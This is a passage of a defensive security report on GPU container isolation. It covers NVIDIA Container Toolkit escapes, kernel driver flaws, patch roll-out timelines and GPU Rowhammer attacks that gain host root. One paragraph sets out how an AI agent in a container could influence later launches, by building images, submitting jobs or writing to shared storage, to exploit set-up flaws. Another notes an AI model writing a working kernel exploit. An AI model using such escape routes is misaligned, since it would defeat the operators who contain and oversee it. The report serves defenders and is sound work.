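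Updating the Container Toolkit does not fix flaws in the GPU driver, which need separate patches. NVIDIA's driver bulletin of 30 September 2026 covered 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, 63 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The affected parts included the GPU's firmware and the driver code that runs in the kernel.

An operator can respond to these escapes by updating the toolkit, switching off one of its features or using different set-up software, while keeping the same driver. Doing without the kernel driver is much harder, because every GPU program in an ordinary container needs it.

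### Who controls the image

Most of the known attacks require the attacker to control what goes into a container before it starts. The table shows whether each attack requires this and whether CDI, the standard format for device descriptions, avoids the flaw.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Does CDI avoid it? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A crafted image | Yes | 1.16.2, incompletely |
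| CVE-2025-23359 | Files in the container, shared storage and timing | Yes | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A crafted image | Not in all versions | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | A crafted image | Not in all versions | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Not specified, but includes timing | Not specified | 1.19.1 |

Users who submit images to a shared service already have this control. Wiz considers the danger greatest in managed AI services that run customers' containers on shared GPUs. It also notes that the vulnerable host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, because an attacker could trick a developer into running a malicious image or tamper with a repository the host already uses.

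An AI agent that starts inside an image chosen by its operator has fewer options, because the set-up software has finished preparing the container before the agent can act. The agent would have to influence a later launch, for example by submitting a job with an image it had built or by changing an image that the operator will use again. Many coding agents can build images, and an agent with a user's cluster credentials may also be able to submit jobs. Whether an agent has this route depends on the permissions its operator gives it.

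The evidence on CVE-2025-23359 is less clear. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit mount_files Time-Of-Check Time-Of-Use Race Condition* (2025) states that an attacker must first be able to run code in a container, and doesn't mention a crafted image. The affected function mounts files during set-up, so a container would presumably still have to launch during the attack. But an agent that can write to storage shared with other containers might be able to interfere with their launches. For CVE-2026-24260, the public description is too brief to show whether an agent in an ordinary image could exploit it.

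This makes a list of approved images more useful against set-up flaws than against kernel flaws, because the list can keep a maliciously crafted image from reaching the set-up software. The list only works if users and their agents can't alter the approved images or add new ones.

### How much the remedies remove

Switching off risky defaults can remove a whole route of attack. When NVIDIA stopped mounting compatibility libraries from the image, attackers could no longer exploit that operation on hosts with the default settings. But the change also meant that some images with newer CUDA software wouldn't work with an older driver. Useful features are hard to keep switched off, and NVIDIA restored forward compatibility in the very next version, which introduced a new flaw. Operators who don't need forward compatibility can still disable the hook that provides it.

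CDI makes a more basic change by letting a background service generate a host's device descriptions automatically, without reading any untrusted image. This has been possible since version 1.18.0. NVIDIA deprecated the older method in that version but still supports it.

CDI avoids the code behind CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, but it still uses hooks, and both flaws fixed in version 1.17.8 were in hooks. NVIDIA's list of affected versions for each of these two flaws includes the note "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". This could mean that CDI was the only vulnerable mode before 1.17.5, or that CDI was vulnerable only before 1.17.5. Either way, CDI was vulnerable before that version. Red Hat takes the second reading and considers its AI product safe because it uses CDI with a later version.

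CDI also leaves more of the mounting to runC, which has had similar flaws. This is probably an improvement, since every container on the host already depends on runC and operators have to keep it patched anyway. NVIDIA has also reduced the number of hooks. By default, version 1.18.0 no longer includes a hook that changed file permissions, because the bug it worked around had been fixed long before.

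Setting up the container without root limits the damage that a flaw in the software can do. For example, if an image caused Enroot to mount the wrong directory during set-up, the container should gain access only to files that the user could already read. Supercomputing centres with rootless containers are therefore less exposed to these flaws than cloud services, even though their users routinely bring their own images.

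Rootless containers offer weaker protection when the operator wants to isolate a program from the account of the user who runs it. An AI agent that escapes from one may still reach that user's files, access keys and other jobs.

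## The host's GPU kernel driver as a way in

A flaw in the kernel driver can expose the host to any running GPU program, even one that could not affect how its container was built.

### From the program to the GPU

gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for relaying GPU commands out of a sandbox, describes the parts of NVIDIA's driver that handle a request for GPU memory, such as one from a PyTorch program in a container.

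The program calls the driver library, which opens the control file (/dev/nvidiactl) and the GPU's file (such as /dev/nvidia0). The library writes the request to a structure in memory and issues an ioctl on one of these files with a pointer to that structure. The kernel then calls the function that nvidia.ko registered for the file.

Both files lead to the same function, though most commands are valid on only one of the two kinds of file. The function handles a few commands itself and passes most to the resource manager, the part of the driver that tracks what each program has created on the GPU. The resource manager reads the structure, checks the request and creates an object to represent the new memory.

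NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 include a GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs NVIDIA's firmware and can take over many of the resource manager's tasks. The kernel driver sends messages to the GSP and acts on the replies. A container's command can therefore become input to two privileged programs, one in the host's kernel and one on the GPU.

If the program needs direct access to the new memory, the library opens another device file, issues an ioctl that links the memory to it, and asks Linux to map that file into the program's address space. The program can then read and write the memory without further commands. The program usually launches calculations in a similar way, by writing to a queue that the GPU reads. Because the kernel driver mainly creates, maps and frees resources, a log of a job's ioctls contains little information about what the job computes.

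The separate nvidia-uvm.ko module manages the address space that the CPU and GPU share, which NVIDIA calls Unified Virtual Memory (UVM). When GPU code touches a page that is in main memory, the GPU raises a page fault and the module moves the page to the GPU. A page fault on the CPU makes the module move it back. GPU code can therefore cause kernel code to run without issuing an ioctl, and gVisor cannot intercept those faults. According to gVisor, performance-sensitive programs mostly copy data explicitly instead of using this feature. But CUDA programs need the UVM device file even when they copy data explicitly, so an operator can't withhold it from them.

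### What the container's restrictions check

Namespaces and cgroups control which device files a container can open, but they don't inspect the ioctls that follow. Linux passes even malformed ioctls to the driver.

Seccomp filters can check the request number, but NVIDIA's interface uses a few numbers for many operations. One request number covers a large family of control commands, and the specific command is given in a structure in memory that filters can't read. A filter therefore can't distinguish a request for the driver's version from one that changes how other programs may share the caller's objects. The class of object to create is also specified in memory, out of the filter's reach.

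The driver therefore has to check each call's parameters itself. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23278* describes a flaw on both Windows and Linux in which the driver didn't properly validate an index. A call with crafted parameters could exploit this to tamper with data or cause a denial of service. Checks on device files would not have stopped this attack, because it needs only the access that a GPU job already has.

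In older versions of NVIDIA's UNIX driver (before 295.40), any local user who could read and write the GPU's device file could access arbitrary memory, according to the vulnerability database Intruder.

Operators can still keep jobs that don't use a GPU from reaching the driver by giving them no GPU device files. Using one standard configuration for every container on a GPU node exposes the driver to those jobs for no benefit.

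### How the driver keeps programs apart

The driver has its own system for separating programs. It identifies each object by a number, called a handle, and arranges the objects in a tree. For example, a block of memory belongs to a particular GPU, which belongs to a particular client. By default, a program using one open copy of the control file cannot use objects created through another. An attacker who guesses the handle of another tenant's memory should therefore get an error.

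The other main barrier is the GPU's page tables. A GPU program cannot address another tenant's memory if the tables contain no entry for it.

The driver separates two programs the same way whether or not they share a container, so placing each tenant in its own container adds little protection at the driver level.

The separation can fail without memory corruption. CVE-2026-24190, which NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, was a missing authorisation check in the driver's kernel-mode layer. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026), a local user could improperly access GPU resources, possibly leading to code execution.

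### How one bug can defeat every container

The kernel keeps a container's boundaries as records in its memory of which user each process belongs to, which namespaces it sees and which cgroup limits it. The GPU driver runs in the same memory with the same privileges, so a driver bug that lets a program write to the wrong part of kernel memory can let it change those records.

Use-after-free flaws are a common example. The driver frees a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it, and the kernel then uses the same memory for something else. When the driver follows the old pointer, it reads or changes the new contents. An attacker who can influence those contents may be able to take control of the kernel.

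Metzger and colleagues note that the code serving an ioctl can reach the credentials of the process that made the call. An attacker in control of that code can set the process's user number to zero, which makes it root. Root privileges in the host's kernel are enough to leave the container's namespaces, read other containers' memory and rewrite the GPU's page tables. (Faults in the GPU's memory can also corrupt those tables, without a bug in the driver's code.)

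Rootless containers don't prevent an attack through the host's GPU driver, because the driver runs in the same kernel that enforces the limits on an ordinary user. Giving each tenant a different GPU doesn't prevent it either, because one copy of the driver controls all the NVIDIA GPUs on the host.

Not every memory bug gives an attacker this much. Linux makes corruption harder to exploit by placing its code and data at unpredictable addresses, among other defences. A failed attempt often crashes the machine, which is still serious on a shared node because it ends every tenant's job there.

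### The published record

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches. The gVisor project found in 2023 that a new batch appeared every three or four months, and NVIDIA kept roughly to that schedule in 2026. The January bulletin listed three GPU-driver flaws, according to heise's *Nvidia Security Vulnerabilities*. The May bulletin listed 13, and the 30 September bulletin listed 98.

The May flaws are easier to assess because public records describe each one. The Japanese technology site ASCII dates the bulletin to 18 May and lists eight flaws rated high and five rated medium. One of the 13 affects only Windows. Another, CVE-2026-24198, can be exploited only by an attacker who already has high privileges. Secualive.jp's *CVE-2025-33221* (2026) lists the same requirement for CVE-2025-33221, but Cybersecurity Help scores that flaw as needing only low privileges.

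That leaves ten flaws open to an ordinary local user, the position of a typical program in a GPU container. The descriptions of eight of them name Linux:

| Flaw | Class | Worst listed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187 | Use after free | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Missing authorisation | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24192 | Faulty number conversion, causing a buffer overflow | Code execution |
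| CVE-2026-24193 | Write outside the intended memory | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24194 | Improper permission handling | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24196 | Read outside the intended memory | Disclosure of information |
| CVE-2026-24195 | Improper input validation in UVM | Denial of service |
| CVE-2026-24182 | Improper locking | Denial of service |

The other two, CVE-2026-24197 and CVE-2026-24199, can cause a denial of service, but their descriptions don't name an operating system. One is a fault in reconfiguring MIG partitions, a task operators normally reserve for administrators. The other is a race condition in a kernel module. NVIDIA fixed the May flaws for data-centre GPUs on Linux in driver versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, one for each supported branch.

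TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that the May bulletin included two UVM flaws on Linux that could cause a denial of service without elevated permissions. Later records support only one of them. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026), dated 21 May, describes that flaw as improper input validation in UVM. By 26 May, the description in Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026) had changed to a permission flaw in a kernel-mode handler that might allow code execution. An operator who read only the first description could easily have given the patch too low a priority.

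Sources also disagree about the remaining UVM flaw, CVE-2026-24195. stack.watch's *DoS via Improper Input Validation in NVIDIA UVM (Display Driver)* (2026) rates it as requiring no privileges and able to cause harm beyond the vulnerable component. NVD's *CVE-2026-24195* (2026) includes an assessment by NIST, the US standards agency, that rates it as requiring low privileges and causing no wider harm. The difference in privileges hardly matters on a GPU cluster, since a user who can run a job has enough privileges under either rating.

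The 98 flaws in the September bulletin, 63 of them rated high, include use-after-free errors, integer overflows, type confusion and faulty access checks, according to Security NEXT. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the same total, reports another 16 in NVIDIA's software for virtual GPUs, and lists Linux driver 615.71.09 among the fixed versions. Neither summary breaks down the 98 by operating system or by the privileges an attacker needs. If the proportions were the same as in May, ordinary Linux users could exploit between 60 and 75 of them, but that estimate is weak because the May bulletin covered only 13 flaws.

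### What the numbers can and can't show

A bulletin counts the flaws that people found, reported and fixed in a given period, so the number can rise because more people are looking or have better tools. The increase from 3 to 13 to 98 in nine months therefore doesn't mean that the driver became 30 times less secure. Most of these flaws were probably in the code long before anyone reported them. NVIDIA credited outside researchers for some of the May reports, including a group at Seoul National University.

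Other software also had many fixes that autumn. DeMaio (2026), in *Tumbleweed Monthly Update*, counts 91 numbered vulnerabilities fixed across three Linux kernel releases in October, and about two dozen in the download tool curl. More intensive searching is therefore a likely explanation for NVIDIA's figures. The comparison is rough because kernel developers assign numbers to many bugs without first showing that anyone could exploit them.

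The share of flaws rated high hardly changed, from 62% in May to 64% in September. NVIDIA assigns these ratings itself, but they suggest that the September total wasn't inflated mainly by trivial bugs.

NVIDIA began publishing source code for an open version of its kernel modules in 2022, which also makes them easier to search for flaws. gVisor's description of the command path is based on that code. In 2023 the open version didn't support GPU virtualisation and lacked some commands that the closed version accepted, but Google had already moved its operating system for containers to the open modules. The driver libraries and the GSP's firmware remain closed, so outsiders can audit only some of the code that handles a container's commands.

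A severity rating estimates the harm if an attack succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the attack works in practice. Public descriptions of the flaws are often a single sentence, so gVisor's developers couldn't tell from them how many past flaws gVisor's filtering would have stopped.

There is little evidence of attacks on NVIDIA's driver. heise's *Nvidia graphics card drivers on Linux and Windows vulnerable* reported that NVIDIA had given no indication that attackers were exploiting the May flaws. In the database entry *CVE-2026-24194*, which covers one of the flaws that might allow code execution, CISA recorded no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. A statistical forecast in the same entry put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.17%.

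This is reassuring about widespread attacks, but less so about a skilled intruder on one cluster. heise also noted that administrators had no known signs of compromise to look for, so some attacks could have gone unnoticed. Attackers have already exploited GPU-driver flaws on Android phones.

AMD's record is hard to compare with Nvidia's because AMD's GPU driver is part of the Linux kernel's own source, so many of its bugs are listed among the kernel's vulnerabilities instead of in AMD's bulletins. A low count in those bulletins is therefore no evidence that the driver is safer. AMD did issue an advisory for CVE-2026-43603, which Rankiteo's *Nvidia and AMD* describes as a flaw in the driver that an application could trigger through a memory-management interface and that could crash the system. AMD's driver also runs in the host's kernel and takes commands from containers, so switching to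 it would replace one large trusted driver with another.

### How long a known flaw stays open

A patch protects a node only after someone installs it. Replacing a kernel driver normally means unloading the old one, which isn't possible while programs are using the GPU. So the operator usually drains the node, letting current jobs finish without starting new ones, then updates the driver and often reboots.

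OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for research-computing sites, told administrators to apply the May update as soon as operations allowed. It prioritized shared GPU systems and machines running untrusted or externally supplied work, and warned that some updates might require restarts.

A simple calculation for a hypothetical 100-node cluster shows how much the drain can matter. The operator updates nodes in groups, waiting for every job in a group to finish and then taking half a day to install and check the driver. The wait equals the maximum job length. In the cautious plans, the operator tests the driver for five days and then updates ten nodes at a time. In the emergency plan, the operator tests it for one day and then drains all the nodes together.

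| Plan | First nodes patched | Last nodes patched | Average exposure per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, jobs up to 2 days | Day 3.5 | Day 3.5 | 3.5 days |
| Cautious, jobs up to 2 days | Day 7.5 | Day 30 | About 19 days |
| Cautious, jobs up to 7 days | Day 12.5 | Day 80 | About 46 days |

NVIDIA's May and September bulletins were 135 days apart. If each contained a flaw that a tenant could exploit, an average node would run with a publicly known flaw for about 3% of that time under the emergency plan. Under the cautious plans, this would rise to 14% with two-day jobs and 34% with seven-day jobs.

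These figures are illustrative, and real clusters may do better. Many AI training jobs regularly save their progress, so operators can stop them early and restart them without losing much work. Operators can also send untrusted jobs only to nodes that already have the new driver.

The emergency plan may waste no more computing time than updating the nodes in groups. If the jobs' remaining run times are spread evenly between zero and two days, each node waits an average of one day for the slowest job and then spends half a day on the update. The total loss is about 150 node-days either way. But draining all the nodes together stops the whole cluster at once, and a faulty driver would then affect every node.

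NVIDIA can also release a fix before the bulletin that discloses the flaw. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates a Windows driver with the May fixes to 28 April, 20 days before NVIDIA published the flaws. Operators who wait for the bulletin before updating are exposed for longer than those who install routine updates. If NVIDIA also releases the Linux fixes early, an attacker can compare the published source of the old and new kernel modules and may work out what was fixed before the bulletin appears.

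Attackers may be able to exploit a kernel flaw before a cautious roll-out of the fix is complete. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) reports that Linux developers disclosed CVE-2026-98432, a use-after-free flaw in the kernel's network code, on 15 October. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model had developed a working exploit, which gained root access to certain Linux servers in a laboratory. The flaw was not in a GPU driver, and there were no reports of real attacks. Ubuntu's standard kernels still lacked a fix on 29 October, although the Linux developers had released one.

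Under the cautious plan, 80 of the 100 nodes would still be unpatched after 12 days if jobs last two days, and all 100 would be if jobs last seven days.

Some operators are much slower. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier lists a financial customer's GPU servers after the May bulletin. Only three of the 11 had the fixed driver version for their branch or a later one. Seven had older versions, and one used a branch for which ASCII lists no fix.

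The customer's network has no outside connection, so each update must be transferred offline and formally approved. The supplier asked whether patching was mandatory on such a network, since exploiting the flaw requires local access. Isolating the network makes it harder for an outsider to get in, but does little to stop a malicious job inside it from exploiting a driver flaw.

### Making the trusted driver smaller

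Patching removes known flaws one at a time. Researchers have also tried to reduce the amount of driver code an attacker can use to take over the kernel.

Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach (2014) observed in *Glider* that much of a GPU driver manages resources and only part of it keeps programs apart. So they moved most of the management code into a library inside each application, where it runs with only that application's rights. A smaller module stayed in the kernel to assign the GPU and its memory to one application at a time and enforce the boundaries between applications.

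This works only if the hardware can limit the memory each application reaches through the GPU, and applications can't change those limits through the controls exposed to them. The kernel must also be able to tell which application a GPU interrupt belongs to.

The researchers built a full version for an AMD Radeon card and a proof of concept for an Intel GPU. The design reduced trusted code by about 35% on the Radeon and 38% on the Intel GPU, and the attack surface by about 84% and 90%. The attack surface shrank more because the remaining module had a much narrower interface. Performance didn't drop, and programs that frequently called the driver ran slightly faster because many system calls became ordinary function calls.

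Glider is still evidence that a driver can expose far less of the kernel without being rewritten. But its GPUs supported only one execution context, so applications took turns on them. The figures are a poor guide to how much an operator could remove from NVIDIA's current driver, which handles UVM, MIG and links between GPUs. They also measure code and interfaces, so 90% less attack surface doesn't necessarily mean 90% fewer exploitable flaws.

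In 2025, Metzger and colleagues moved the Mali driver into its own process. They left a small framework in the kernel and kept the GPU's page tables out of the driver's control. A separate kernel component, which the operating system's vendor would check, creates page table entries only for memory that belongs to GPU buffers. This stops an attacker who takes over the driver process from using the GPU to reach the rest of memory.

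A second version of the design used CHERI, a processor technology in which hardware enforces what memory each pointer may access. This let the driver and its applications share an address space safely, and reduced the average slowdown from 7.9% to 6% and the worst from 48.2% to 36.6%. The slowdown depended partly on how often a program sent work to the GPU. Large AI jobs that keep a GPU busy for long periods might therefore slow down less, but the test system was too small to confirm this.

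The two designs also differ in how well they protect tenants from each other. In Glider, each application has its own copy of the management code, so a bug there mostly harms the application that triggers it. The Cambridge driver process serves several applications, so an attacker who took it over could probably interfere with other tenants' work on the GPU, though the attacker would still be outside the kernel.

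NVIDIA's GSP also moves some driver work out of the host's kernel and into firmware. This may protect the kernel from some bugs, but the firmware is privileged, shared by every program on that GPU, and still has to handle requests from untrusted containers.

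## Memory faults that let GPU code attack the driver

The kernel driver acts on messages from the GPU as well as on commands from containers. In 2026, researchers found that an ordinary GPU program could corrupt the GPU's memory, forge these messages and take over the host's kernel. The memory corruption depends on a physical weakness in the chips that a software update can't remove, but NVIDIA could change how the driver handles data from the GPU, which the kernel takeover depends on.

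### How repeated reads corrupt memory

DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation lets a little charge leak from neighbouring rows, so a program that activates the same row often enough can flip a bit in a nearby row, an effect called Rowhammer. The usual access checks don't stop this because the program never accesses the memory it changes.

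Memory chips limit the problem by refreshing every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Many chips also detect rows that are accessed unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. But they can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers can overwhelm this defence by also accessing decoy rows.

Researchers had studied Rowhammer in processors' main memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first showed it on a separate graphics card. Their paper, *GPUHammer*, lists GPU memory's faster refresh and undocumented defences among the reasons for the delay. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and changed one bit in another program's AI model, reducing its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

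Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that the attack produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks (separate sections of a chip) on a single card. It could only damage data, and gave the attacker no control over the GPU.

### From a flipped bit to control of GPU memory

An attacker gains much more by flipping a bit in a page table. Each entry in a GPU's page table maps an address that a program uses to the number of a page in physical memory. A single flip can change that number considerably, for example from 5 (0101 in binary) to 13 (1101). The program still uses the same address but now reaches a page that the driver never gave it.

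If the new page holds another tenant's data, the program can read or alter that data. If it holds part of the program's own page table, the program can write new entries that point to any page in the GPU's memory. The GPU still checks every address against the page tables, so it accepts addresses that use the altered entries. One well-placed bit flip can therefore give a program control of the GPU's entire memory.

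Three teams independently published attacks of this kind in spring 2026, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of its target and produced far more bit flips than GPUHammer. TechRadar reports an average of 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while a later comparison by GPUHammer's Toronto group lists 95. Another of the attacks, GeForge, produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

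GDDRHammer and GeForge could both extend from the GPU into the host. A page-table entry records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so an attacker who can write entries can point the GPU at main memory. But the IOMMU limits that access, and both attacks needed it to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says that off is the usual factory setting.

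### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

The third attack worked with the IOMMU on. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from an unprivileged CUDA program on an A6000 with error correction off. It found 34 bit flips in six memory banks, and nine of those flips could be used to corrupt a page table. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average. After that, the program needed about 17 seconds to gain control of the GPU's memory.

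With this control, Lin and colleagues recovered secret keys from another program's encryption software in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library. This reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%. The models' weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the change.

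The attack on the host matters more for container isolation. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through buffers in main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. Normally only the GPU's privileged parts, such as the GSP, write to these buffers. But the IOMMU can't distinguish the GSP's writes from those of a user's program that has taken control of the page tables.

The driver used values from these buffers without checking them properly. Some values set how much data to copy, how often to repeat an operation, or which list item to use, so a false one could make the driver read or write outside the intended memory. Lin and colleagues inspected the code and found dozens of places where the driver used GPU data without proper checks. They used one to change kernel memory and give their program root access on the host, even though the IOMMU worked as designed.

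The same attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, so the bug persisted across releases. The attack assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by another method. It left the GPU needing a reset, but the host kept running.

A container wouldn't have prevented any of this, because it has to let a GPU program run code on the GPU and load the driver library. A seccomp filter inspects system calls, so it would miss the forged data, which reaches the driver through shared memory. Giving each tenant a separate GPU wouldn't have prevented the host takeover either, since all the GPUs share one driver.

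The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. They also informed Google, which paid them a $600 bounty.

### Why error correction stopped being enough

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair some errors. The GPUs in these experiments appear to use one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data. This can correct one flipped bit. It can detect two but not correct them, so the GPU stops the affected work. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and continues with bad data.

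ECC stopped the early attacks because they rarely flipped two bits in the same 16 bytes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's July 2025 notice, which recommended ECC because the researchers themselves had found it effective.

The Toronto group then made flips much more common. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the chip's extra refreshes were less frequent than earlier work had assumed, so they activated the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. They tested four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) for 24 hours on each of four banks. With ECC off, the cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Corrupting the A6000's page tables and gaining control of memory took about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

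A rough calculation shows why this matters for ECC. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* groups of 16 bytes, about *n*²/2*N* groups should contain two flips. For the A5000, with 94,389 flips in about 16.8 million groups, this predicts 266 double flips, and Lin and colleagues found 306. For the A6000 it predicts 49, and they found 53. The formula therefore gives a reasonable idea of what each attack would do to a whole A6000 with 48 gigabytes:

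| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Double flips expected on the whole card |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.0001 |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.0007 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | 0.2 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | About 4,700 |

GPUThor's flip rate is about 150 times GDDRHammer's, but it should produce more than 20,000 times as many double flips. ECC went from protecting memory almost completely to failing routinely, even though the error-correcting code itself did not change.

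Lin and colleagues confirmed this by testing the A6000 with ECC on. Across four banks, they recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as reported for cloud systems, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for almost a quarter of the day. The Hacker News reported an earlier version of the results, which covered one bank and showed one error every two hours.

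The A6000 test also produced one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware made a false correction. With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the researchers used this error to gain root on the host by the same route through the driver as in GPUBreach.

The detected errors were less useful to an attacker. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one, which was long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off. The researchers didn't show a way to do the same with the IOMMU on. Both versions of the attack assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which made its memory layout predictable. The search for suitable flips took about four days.

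One silent error is too little evidence to estimate how often an attacker would find another. But the four banks make up only about 1% of the card's memory, so a longer search would probably reveal more errors.

Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor on four GPUs, but only the A6000 had error correction (ECC) on. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on.

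NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), it recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. The flaw has no CVE number, and updating the driver alone doesn't fully fix it.

According to OSG, NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The IOMMU does limit it, by removing the much more common route through detected errors, but "block" is too strong because of the silent error.

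### What this means for AI clusters

Nobody has demonstrated any of these Rowhammer attacks on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips beside the processor. Most large AI clusters use GPUs of this kind, such as the H100s in Isambard-AI.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on an A30, a data-centre GPU with HBM2. They also found none on several cards with GDDR6 or the related GDDR6X, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA reported no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e with the same access patterns.

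These results are reassuring but limited. The researchers tested one gigabyte of memory on each of these GPUs, with patterns they had developed for other cards, and different chips may need different patterns. GPUThor shows that a low count can be misleading, since the A6000 seemed to have 16 flips per gigabyte until someone found a better method.

The evidence for each setting differs in kind:

| Setting | Result | Kind of evidence |
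|---|---|---|
| A6000, ECC off, IOMMU on | Root on the host | Demonstrated |
| A6000, ECC and IOMMU on | Root on the host, from one silent error | Demonstrated |
| A5000, ECC on | A detected error every 20 minutes | Estimated |
| Laptop RTX 3080 and L4 server GPU | Root on the host | Simulated flips |
| A100 and other HBM GPUs | Silent errors could still lead to root | Conjecture |
| MIG or confidential computing | Unknown | Not tested |

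Nobody has reported a Rowhammer flip on an A100, and reports that GPUThor can take over this GPU seem to be based on a hypothetical argument in the paper. An A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other tenants' work. But its ECC is no stronger against triple flips, so a silent error could still be exploitable if someone produced one.

Lin and colleagues listed GPUBreach as applicable under MPS, NVIDIA's software for running several programs on one GPU at once, but as unknown under MIG and confidential computing (hardware protection that hides a job's data from the host). Both are mainly features of server GPUs with HBM, where the researchers had no bit flips to work with.

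The result with simulated bit flips is probably the most important for AI clusters. Lin and colleagues had no real bit flips on the L4, a server GPU, so they simulated them. The attack on the driver then worked as it had on the A6000, and they say it doesn't depend on the GPU model. An HBM cluster may therefore be safe from the known ways of corrupting GPU memory but still run the same vulnerable driver code. A flaw in the GPU's firmware that gave an attacker similar control might work as well as Rowhammer. NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin listed flaws in GPU firmware, but nobody has shown that any of them could be used this way.

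Smaller clusters are more likely to have exposed hardware. Universities often buy workstation cards, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A4000 and A6000 cards with ECC off by default. OSG says its shared pool has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6, but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed either model as vulnerable. Operators with any of the four confirmed cards have reason to take the danger seriously, especially since GPUBreach's code is public.

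### What the remedies can do

Turning on ECC is the obvious first step for cards with GDDR6. It takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some AI work by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. It stops the attacks that came before GPUThor and turns most of the bit flips useful to GPUThor into crashes. A crash is much better than an escape, but it still lets one tenant disrupt the others. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs whose memory chips have their own ECC turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

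ECC also lets an operator watch for a spike in corrected errors, since an attack like GPUThor causes many of them before it causes an error the attacker can use. The record is incomplete because the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors, and a silent error looks like a corrected one. An operator would therefore do best to remove a suspicious job as soon as the count starts to climb.

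Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2022), a group that includes NVIDIA researchers, proposed two stronger error-correcting codes for GPU memory that would need no more extra bits than the current type and would probably not slow the GPU. They studied accidental errors, so their work doesn't show how well the codes would resist an attacker who chooses where to hammer. Both codes would also need new hardware.

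The same is true of better refresh systems. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes refresh management, which gives the cells near a heavily used row more time to recover. The GDDR6 standard already includes this feature, but it protects a card only if the manufacturer implements it.

Operators can turn on the IOMMU today, and they should check that it is restricting the GPU. It defeats the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks on the host and limits GPUThor to the rare silent errors, but it does not protect another tenant's data in the GPU's own memory.

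NVIDIA could also make page tables harder to corrupt. Its driver places some of them near users' data, and GPUBreach relied on this to get an entry next to rows that the attacker could hammer. The driver could instead keep page tables in a separate area surrounded by unused rows, or place them unpredictably. This software change should work on existing cards. It wouldn't protect ordinary data, so an attacker could still damage another user's model, as GPUHammer did.

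GPUBreach also needed UVM to control where the page tables went. Disabling UVM would block the published method, but many CUDA programs depend on UVM.

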